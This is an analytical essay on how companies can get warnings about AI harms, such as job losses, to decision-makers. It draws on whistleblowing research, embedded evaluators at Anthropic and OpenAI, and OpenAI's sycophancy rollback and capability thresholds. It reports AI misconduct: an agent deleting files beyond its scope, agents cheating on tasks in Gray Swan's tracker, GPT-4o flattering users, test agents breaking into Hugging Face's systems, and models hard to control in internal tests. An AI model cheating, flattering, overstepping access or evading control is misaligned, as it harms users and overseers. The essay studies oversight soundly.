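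*Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures* (Jasa, Le and Nie, 2025) reduces this problem by matching each firm that has an officer with a similar firm that doesn't. It still finds higher ratings at firms with an officer. But matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure, and a chief executive's private commitment is hard to measure. Ratings may also rise because a new officer reports more of what the firm already does. The evidence makes it plausible that an officer helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

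This evidence also applies poorly to job losses because Chen's example of harmful conduct is a company caught polluting a river, and a slow fall in hiring is unlikely to cause that kind of scandal. An agent company that wants its executive to look for such harms would have to make this an explicit part of the job, as Chen suggests companies do for beneficial activities.

Some features of a board committee also seem to matter. *Steering Sustainability* (2026) reports that companies have better environmental, social and governance scores when they have a social-responsibility committee and when more of its members are independent directors, though results vary by country and industry. *CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance* (2025) reports better results on carbon emissions where the committee has an independent chair and meets more often. Companies choose their committees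 too, so the same caution applies. Still, a committee that meets often and can question managers freely is a more promising choice than one that only approves an annual report.

### An agent built from several teams' tools

An agent adds a problem that appointing a new executive won't solve. Several teams may each own part of the agent and do their work properly, while nobody is responsible for what the parts do together. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) proposes giving each such gap an owner, a trigger that reveals the problem and an authority to contain it.

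Suppose the support agent uses a file tool from the storage team, a billing tool from the payments team and a model from an outside supplier. Iyer's scheme might look like this.

| What goes wrong | Owner | Trigger | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file tool deletes files that it should only archive | The tool's owner | The tool's actual effect differs from its declared one | Disable the tool or fix its version |
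| The agent marks an account as inactive, then runs a clean-up that deletes inactive accounts' files | The owner of the agent's workflow | The record of its steps shows an effect outside its permitted scope | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
| The agent estimates a 73% chance that a customer is leaving, and the billing system records a cancellation | Someone both teams have named | A check on confidence at the point where the estimate changes hands | Correct the records in both systems |
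| The supplier's update makes answers worse | The model's owner | A monitor detects falling quality | Restore the old version after checking later effects |
| A prompt or tool changes without notice | The owner of changes | A detector finds the change | Freeze the agent until someone has reviewed it |

The deleted files in the second row show why giving each component an owner isn't enough. The agent is allowed both to mark accounts as inactive and to run the clean-up, so neither the storage team nor the agent team sees an error in its own part. Under the scheme, the workflow's owner is responsible for the sequence of steps.

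The cancelled account is an example of a failure between teams. If the agent team restores an earlier version of the agent, the account stays cancelled because the billing system has already acted. Iyer compares this kind of failure to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme in which an automated system treated averaged income as people's actual income. The scheme raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. Robodebt estimated income with simple arithmetic, not an AI model, but it shows that a gap between two systems can harm many people outside both.

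To judge how well a team is prepared for a failure, Iyer gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for detecting it, containing it and passing it to an accountable owner. A total of 2 or less counts as low coverage. In one scenario, a supplier's model becomes more variable while its average output stays the same. No alarm goes off (0), somebody can restore the old model once a person has found the cause (1), and neither team owns the problem (0), so the total is 1.

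Iyer applied the scoring to three model teams. The conventional software team and the team that used some AI had no failures with low coverage, while the team whose agents act on their own had five. When Iyer gave that team owners for tools, sequences of actions and the boundaries between teams, coverage of all five failures rose above the low band, although the team got no new alarms or powers.

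Iyer reached this conclusion by reasoning from the premise that teams building agents lack those owners, without observing any teams at work. Three engineering managers reviewed the scenarios and recognized nearly all of them, but two doubted that anyone would make the recommended fix at the boundary between teams.

The scoring also favours ownership. Naming an undisputed owner for the more variable model would raise the total by 2 points to 3, which counts as medium coverage, but still nobody could detect the change. Having an owner who lacks information may give a team false confidence, and that danger is greater for job losses than for deleted files.

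All of Iyer's scenarios are operational failures, but the same three questions can be asked about jobs. The owner could be the engineer, the trigger could be a fall in entry-level hiring at the 20 largest clients, and the authority could be the power to make the agent draft replies for staff by default. None of the monitors in the table would detect the fall in hiring, so someone has to keep calling the clients. As with the cancelled account, changing the setting back wouldn't undo what clients had already done, and a client that has closed its training programme for new support staff may not reopen it.

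### Expertise or independence

Companies with sustainability departments face a similar choice about where to put people. Imperial College Business School's *Chief Sustainability Officer role faces identity crisis, says Imperial study* (2023) describes interviews with 37 sustainability executives, whose expertise, status and team sizes varied widely. One "big tension" was whether to put all the people and skills into a central function.

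The main argument for keeping responsibility with the agent team is its knowledge. Its members know which settings they can change in a day and which would take a quarter, and they hear about decisions before they are made. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, some product teams tried to hand all the ethics work to specialists, even though only the product team understood the model well enough to do it. The director who had never consulted his company's fairness team also had a point that a small group can't audit every product.

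Independence matters because the team's targets conflict with reducing the harm. If the product manager's bonus depends on how many queries the agent resolves alone, a champion who reports to that manager would find it hard to recommend that the agent resolve fewer. An outside reviewer can make that recommendation with less personal risk, but may not know enough to propose a workable alternative.

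A company can have some people investigate a harm and others decide whether to accept it. In the example, the engineer would get set-aside time to call the clients and work out the options. The central group would require a short assessment when the team first plans a new degree of automation, and look closely only at the products it flags. A named executive who isn't judged on the agent's sales would settle disagreements and could delay a release. The engineer would then not have to bring bad news to a launch meeting alone. This arrangement resembles the compulsory assessments that some interviewees praised, but nobody has tested it on job losses.

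The more the team stands to lose from a remedy, the more independent the decision-maker needs to be. Changing a default setting takes a day, and the product manager can reasonably approve it. If the calls show that clients stop hiring wherever the agent works alone, the remedy might be to sell less automation, and the executive should make that decision.

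## Getting warnings to people who can act on them

A named executive can delay a release only after hearing a reason to. In the running example, the engineer has finished her calls and found that entry-level hiring at the 20 largest clients fell from 160 to 120, but barely changed at similar companies that considered the agent and didn't buy it. In three weeks the team will release a version of the agent that answers customers on its own by default. The engineer thinks the executive should see her figures first, but she reports to the product manager and has never met the executive.

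### Where a warning can stop

Her figures could stop at any of five points on the way.

| Point | What happens to the figures |
|---|---|
| Fear | The engineer expects a bad review for questioning the launch and keeps them to herself |
| No route | She wants to pass them on, but the company has forms only for software incidents and misconduct |
| A filtering manager | The product manager reduces them to "some clients are hiring less" in a weekly summary |
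| An overloaded reader | The executive gets 60 summaries that week and reads the ones about outages |
| No duty to answer | The executive reads the figures, finds them interesting and does nothing before the release |

A summary has to leave things out, so the product manager may not be hiding anything. But a manager whose bonus depends on the launch will probably find this detail easy to omit.

If the engineer sends her figures and hears nothing, she can't tell whether the product manager cut them, the executive never opened the summary, or the executive read it and did nothing. A company that wants to fix how warnings reach the people who can act on them has to trace a few real ones and find out where each stopped.

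Small losses at each of the five points add up. As an invented example, if each point let four warnings in five through, only about a third would reach a decision (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Removing one obstacle completely would raise the share to 41%. Adding a separate route to a different reader would raise it to only about 52%, because both routes depend on the same frightened person speaking up. These figures treat the obstacles as independent, but in practice someone whose last warning got no answer may not speak up again.

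### What company hotlines show

Much of the evidence on internal warnings comes from whistleblowing systems, the hotlines and web forms through which employees can report problems to management anonymously. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems, supplied the data but withheld names and anything the reporters had written in their own words.

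Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports. Business integrity, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest, accounted for 15.7%, misuse of company assets for 11.8% and workplace safety for 8.1%. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although US law has required public companies to have such systems for accounting complaints since 2002. People seem to use a hotline mostly for things that happen to them or near them. None of these categories clearly covers harm to people outside the company, so a report of the engineer's figures would probably fall among the 8.7% that NAVEX didn't classify.

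Companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the internal reporting system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies typically vary. The heavier users had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

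More reports can go with less trouble because the number of reports a company gets is its number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. A company with 100 problems and a reporting rate of 10% gets 10 reports, while one with 60 problems and a rate of 50% gets 30. An executive who compared only the totals would worry about the wrong company. An article by Stubben and Welch on NAVEX's website describes leadership teams whose stated goal was to have no reports, which a company can achieve by never telling employees that the reporting system exists. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

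But the hotlines may not have caused the difference in lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. A well-run company might promote its hotline and also stay out of court for other reasons. Stubben and Welch argue that serious trouble should produce both more reports and more lawsuits, so it is notable that more reports went with fewer lawsuits. This is a good reply to the idea that reports merely reflect trouble, but good management could still explain both the higher hotline use and the fewer lawsuits.

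The study is also limited as evidence about diffuse societal harm, because it measured fines and lawsuits, which are costs to the company. A young person whom a client never hired is unlikely to sue the agent's maker. A hotline could reveal such harms, or fail to, without changing the outcomes that Stubben and Welch measured.

Some companies must have a reporting channel by law. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that an EU directive requires one at organizations with 50 or more staff, and California requires large AI developers to provide one for catastrophic risks. But Stubben and Welch point out that a company can install a system to comply with the law and then neither promote nor use it. Managers may also dislike having a written record that a court could demand.

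### How busy managers choose what to read

Even when a report gets through the hotline, the recipient may be too busy to read it. *An attention-based view on managing information processing channels in organizations* (Holm, Drogendijk and ul Haq, 2020) discusses how companies can keep new information flowing to overloaded top managers. It cites research which found that managers are reluctant to search for information among employees they don't regularly talk to. Piezunka and Dahlander found that overload also narrows managers' attention to the familiar, and this favours the status quo. An executive with 60 summaries will therefore tend to read about familiar problems such as outages and skip an unfamiliar one raised by an engineer from another part of the company.

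How managers treat information can also affect whether people keep sending it. Reporting is usually voluntary, and people want to know whether their reports reached anyone and led to anything. If they decide that the reports didn't, they may stop. So an executive who ignores the engineer's figures may also miss what the engineer would have reported next year.

Holm and colleagues describe a partial remedy at Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank whose branches make many of their own decisions. Since the 1970s every unit has had to send a monthly report, which managers discuss and filter in a series of meetings before it reaches headquarters. In 2000 the bank added an online system where any employee can enter an idea and read everyone else's. Designated staff review the entries and pass every one to the senior person best placed to deal with it. That person makes a decision and tells the employee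 who had the idea.

The online system gives employees a route around their own managers and makes somebody responsible for replying. Because colleagues can read the entries, the company would find it harder to drop one without anyone noticing. But the account relies partly on the bank's own documents, such as its annual report, and the article is conceptual and doesn't test whether the system works better than others. A reason to delay a release is also less welcome than an idea for improving customer service. Someone with an awkward message may prefer an anonymous hotline to a page the whole company can read.

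Holm and colleagues add that such channels help only when they fit the company's strategy and values. That is a serious obstacle for the engineer, whose company sells automation.

### Staff who spoke out in 2026

In 2026, current or former employees of several AI companies took their concerns to the public. In February, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, some with public farewells. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". According to 10News, Sharma also suggested that it had become difficult to make sure the organization's principles guided its actions. This resembles the decoupling that Ali and colleagues inferred from their interviews.

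David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is especially informative because Robinson had better access than most employees. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Robinson explained the resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson's view that colleagues work hard and try to make good choices, but that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it doesn't take enough care. The essay proposes that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

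Robinson also argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The complaint is more about culture than particular rules. Because Robinson wrote the company's launch safety reports, people with authority probably knew of such concerns and weighed them differently. A better route for warnings wouldn't settle such a disagreement, but a duty to answer them would at least put the company's reasons on record.

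An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reports that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. An internal warning could therefore still stop a release at OpenAI, at least when the warning was a failed test.

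Other news that week may have made employees more cautious. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, argued that nobody could judge whether such a serious step was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Even if the dismissals were fair, colleagues who don't know what the three did may find it hard to tell which disclosures are safe.

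The people who are supposed to receive warnings also leave. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI, including Jan Leike in May 2024, Miles Brundage that October, Andrea Vallone a year later, and then Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team when he left. An employee who had spent a year winning the trust of one of these people would have had to start again with a successor, if there was one.

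*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety or had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

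OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed to allow more security work. The sources are anonymous and chose to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

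These warnings came largely from people whom companies compete to hire. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) describes elite researchers with unusual influence over company policy. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to speak in public. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns to influence policy. An engineer on a support product has less protection. 爱范儿 also quotes online commenters who wanted people who resign on grounds of conscience to disclose how much company stock they had sold. Their wealth doesn't make the warnings wrong, but speaking out is easier for people who can afford to lose their job.

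This probably affects which risks the public hears about. The dissent at these companies was mostly about models that people may be unable to control, and neither company's reply to Axios dealt with jobs. Most safety researchers' work has little to do with a slow fall in hiring at other companies, and safety tests don't detect it. The 2026 record is therefore good evidence that people inside AI companies found internal routes insufficient for frontier risks, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone tried to raise diffuse harms.

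### Outsiders with access to the company

A company can also let outsiders examine its internal information and publish their conclusions. They don't depend on the product manager for a promotion, and they can address the public as well as the executive.

AI companies already used outside testers, but gave them a narrower job. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that groups such as METR and Apollo Research had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model, and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". OpenAI has supported outside pre-release evaluations since GPT-4. These testers examined a model, whereas an embedded assessor can also look at how the company works.

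In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had started getting access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

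| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers for o3, 2025 | Early and near-final versions of the model | OpenAI reported findings in its own documents | OpenAI chose what was relevant to report |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | METR publishes its own results | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
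| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | A scope agreed with each assessor | Assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The lack of a veto is the most important change, and Boero (2026) also emphasizes it in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

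### The August risk report

A disagreement over how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating shows what an outside reader can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

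METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In a review published in November, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out, and METR was free to do so.

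METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

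Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for redacting is sensible, especially when the worry is that AI is advancing too fast. But the redactions also protect its commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

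Speed is another weakness. METR criticized the August report in November, which would be far too late for a release three weeks away. An assessor already working inside the company could warn it sooner, but the warning would help only if somebody there had to respond.

An earlier case suggests how an exchange between a company and an assessor can leave a useful record. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see its original criticism. METR also promised a further update if Anthropic's final wording affected its opinion.

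Critics doubt that any of this amounts to oversight. In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the staff and independence to oversee Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but SE Gyges replied that a government regulator's power over a bank doesn't depend on the bank's permission. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

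Anthropic's announcement requires evaluators to be independent, but mainly by not owning shares in the company or depending on it. SE Gyges is also concerned about friendship, which such a rule doesn't cover. METR's criticism in November is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic in public. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic decides whether the arrangement continues and METR can't delay a release.

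None of these arrangements was designed to study job losses. METR studies what models can do and how companies manage the dangers, and SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, specializes in biology. But a company could give a labour economist similar access. The economist could see which clients had switched on full automation and how many queries their staff no longer handled, then publish totals without naming clients. This is a proposal, and a company that redacts research data to protect its lead might guard its sales data just as closely.

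### Measurement that anyone can see

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders who run a repeatable test on a public product can publish the results without permission. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan did this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests, including how often AI agents cheat on their assigned tasks.

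Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, almost eight times as often. A buyer who relied on a developer's general reputation would miss that difference.

Publishing the cheating rates can get cheating discussed in an agent team's planning meeting without anyone needing the courage to raise it. If the support agent runs on a model near the bottom of the list, a client can ask about it and a salesperson will pass the question on. Cheating then becomes a product risk, and the team has a number it can try to lower. However, the 25 scenarios may not resemble support work, and a developer could improve its score on them without improving its agent's behaviour elsewhere. The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each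 instance would have caused.

Job effects have no such tracker, mainly because nobody can observe them in a test. When an agent cheats during a run, the tester has a record of it, but a support job disappears at a client company, perhaps two years later, when a manager doesn't fill a vacancy. To attribute that to the agent, a tester would have to know what the manager would have done without the agent, and the relevant records belong to the client. Economists can compare occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, but their data aren't organized by product.

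A tracker could probably come closest to warning about job losses by publishing the share of queries that each agent closes without human help, measured the same way for every product. This would show how much work agents are taking over, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result. It would also be an unusual warning, because the company with the highest share would use it in advertising.

### Four rules for a channel

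Since no public measure will get the engineer's figures to the executive, the company needs a channel that can. It mainly has to settle who may use the channel, who must read what comes in, and who must answer and by when. The company in the example might adopt these rules.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Employees, contractors and the staff of client companies, anonymously if they wish |
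| Who must read it? | Two named people in the central group, who may add comments but may not shorten or discard a warning |
| Who must answer? | The executive who can delay the release, in writing and with reasons |
| By when? | Within ten working days, or before the release if that comes sooner |

Opening the reporting channel to clients' staff gives support workers a way to reach a company they otherwise have no relationship with. It wouldn't necessarily bring in a large number of messages. Many of the firms that Stubben and Welch studied accept reports from outsiders, but 92% of the people who stated their connection to the firm were employees. Support workers would have to know that the channel exists, so the company would have to ask its clients to tell them.

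Naming two readers keeps the channel open when one leaves. They fill the role that designated staff have at Handelsbanken, who save senior managers from reading everything but don't decide what deserves an answer. If there are too many warnings, the readers can group similar ones and attach the originals.

The executive must answer the warning but doesn't have to agree with it. The answer should go to the person who sent the warning, or appear where an anonymous sender can find it. It should also state what would change the decision, so that a bare acknowledgement doesn't satisfy the rule.

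The deadline needs a consequence, because an executive who wants a launch to go ahead could otherwise let it pass. One option is to hold the release until the executive answers. That would let anyone stall a product by sending in a complaint, so the company could limit the delay to warnings that the two readers judge to have some evidence behind them, and send the rest to the executive without holding the release. Another option is to pass unanswered warnings to the board committee. This protects the launch date better, but the committee may act too slowly to affect the launch.

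The engineer's release is 15 working days away. An answer within ten days would leave her at least five to change the default setting, which takes one day. The executive might still approve the release and reply that figures from 20 clients are too few. The engineer would then know how many clients she needs to call before the next release.

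## Choosing the events that force a risk review

The executive saw the hiring figures only because one engineer decided to call 20 clients. If she had been on leave, the release would have gone ahead without anyone asking about jobs. A company can depend less on such people by choosing triggers, which are defined events or measurements that require it to review or act on a risk.

### Four kinds of trigger

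AI companies commonly use four kinds.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch gate | A team wants to release a product or an update | Whoever approves releases | The release waits until the product passes |
| Declared sensitive use | The product's purpose matches a list | The team at first, then a central reviewer | A specialist reviews the plan and may set conditions |
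| Capability threshold | Tests suggest that a model could do something dangerous | Senior staff at the developer | The developer adds safeguards or stops development |
| Incident | Something goes wrong and somebody reports it | The people on call | They contain the damage and look for the cause |

A company has to settle all three points for a trigger to work. If it doesn't say who decides, the decision may fall to whoever most wants to release the product. If it doesn't say what must follow, reviewers can hold a meeting and change nothing.

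The four kinds of trigger also work at different times. A launch gate applies to every release, so nobody has to suspect a problem first, but reviewers find only what they test for. Declaring a sensitive use can start a review while the product is still an idea, if the team recognizes its product on the list of sensitive uses. A capability threshold can require safeguards before anyone is harmed. An incident trigger works only after harm has happened and someone has connected it to the product.

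The support agent's file deletions could trigger a risk review either before launch, when testers can check for them, or afterwards, when a customer who loses files will report an incident. The fall in hiring would not trigger a review in either of these ways, because no launch test measures it and nobody will complain about jobs that clients never advertised.

### OpenAI's sycophancy release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

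OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly explains the model's behaviour. The company had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised better training and more testing, but didn't mention that anyone on its staff had doubts before the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, says much more about the review. Before a release, the company used several kinds of check:

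- automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality
- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spent time using the model
- safety tests, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users
- A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings and usage

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

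OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but flattery is unusually easy to notice because users see it in the replies and can complain at once.

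Employees described the decision somewhat differently to The New York Times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Four employees said people in the A/B tests were more likely to return to the new version daily, and the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release.

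The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testers hadn't explicitly flagged the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, some staff had noticed the problem and had a word for it, but their view carried little weight in the launch process.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI had just restored was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

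OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process.

### How the change has held

The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and outside experts found it safer than GPT-4o for people in distress. But in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. A similar interest in usage had favoured the April release, though a target alone doesn't show that anyone overrode a behaviour test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no later launch that OpenAI blocked because of sycophancy.

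OpenAI also kept offering GPT-4o until February 2026. When the company withdrew it, it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. The promise covered new launches, so it didn't oblige the company to remove a model people were already using. Launch gates in general have this weakness, because a product that has passed may not face another review until somebody wants to change it.

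By September 2026, OpenAI had extended blocking tests to its own use of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's hacking ability, so they are weak evidence about flattery. The system card also reports better results on emotional reliance among users under 18, one of the problems that the release process did not cover in April 2025.

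### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for the three kinds of ability the company tracks: helping to create biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

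The decision has several steps.

1. Before a release, staff run automated tests. They have decided in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts.
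4. If the model has crossed it, the group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies.

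Agents matter here because tools let a model act on what it knows. OpenAI's biology tests measure how useful a system's information would be to someone making a weapon and how well the system uses relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. The framework covers any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including major agents that only OpenAI's staff use. A typical support agent built on an existing model would probably fall outside it.

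In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on them, as having High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. OpenAI later said it had set out plans for stronger safeguards that June, as its models approached the High threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

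Within a few months, OpenAI went ahead with a GPT-4o release despite testers' doubts about the model's personality, but added safeguards to ChatGPT agent because it was unsure about the biological risks. A company choosing a trigger should decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear, because someone with a launch date will usually prefer to treat that as permission to go ahead.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research can apply before the speed-up has happened. In November 2026, an amended filing for the company's stock market listing disclosed that it had met the threshold because of expected progress, not the observed effects of current models. Including expected progress makes the threshold less dependent on disputes over past data, such as METR's with Anthropic over the August risk report, but more dependent on the company's own forecast, which outsiders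 can't easily check.

Someone also has to measure whether a threshold has been crossed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework leaves the final decisions to other people, but they would have little to base them on if nobody ran the tests.

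### The training pauses of summer 2026

Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (August 18, 2026) reported a pause that OpenAI had just disclosed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the pause but shows that it covered only some training.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The company doesn't give exact dates for the two-week pause, so part of it may have fallen in July.

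OpenAI said it slowed down because agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It links the two-week pause most directly to the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, and it then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It announced on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold, and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with added safeguards.

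These triggers led to monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. But OpenAI also set the threshold, decided when Astra had met it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient while it had a product waiting for release.

The new monitoring rules are a good example of a well-defined incident trigger because they specify who must respond, by when, and what happens if the responders can't agree. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

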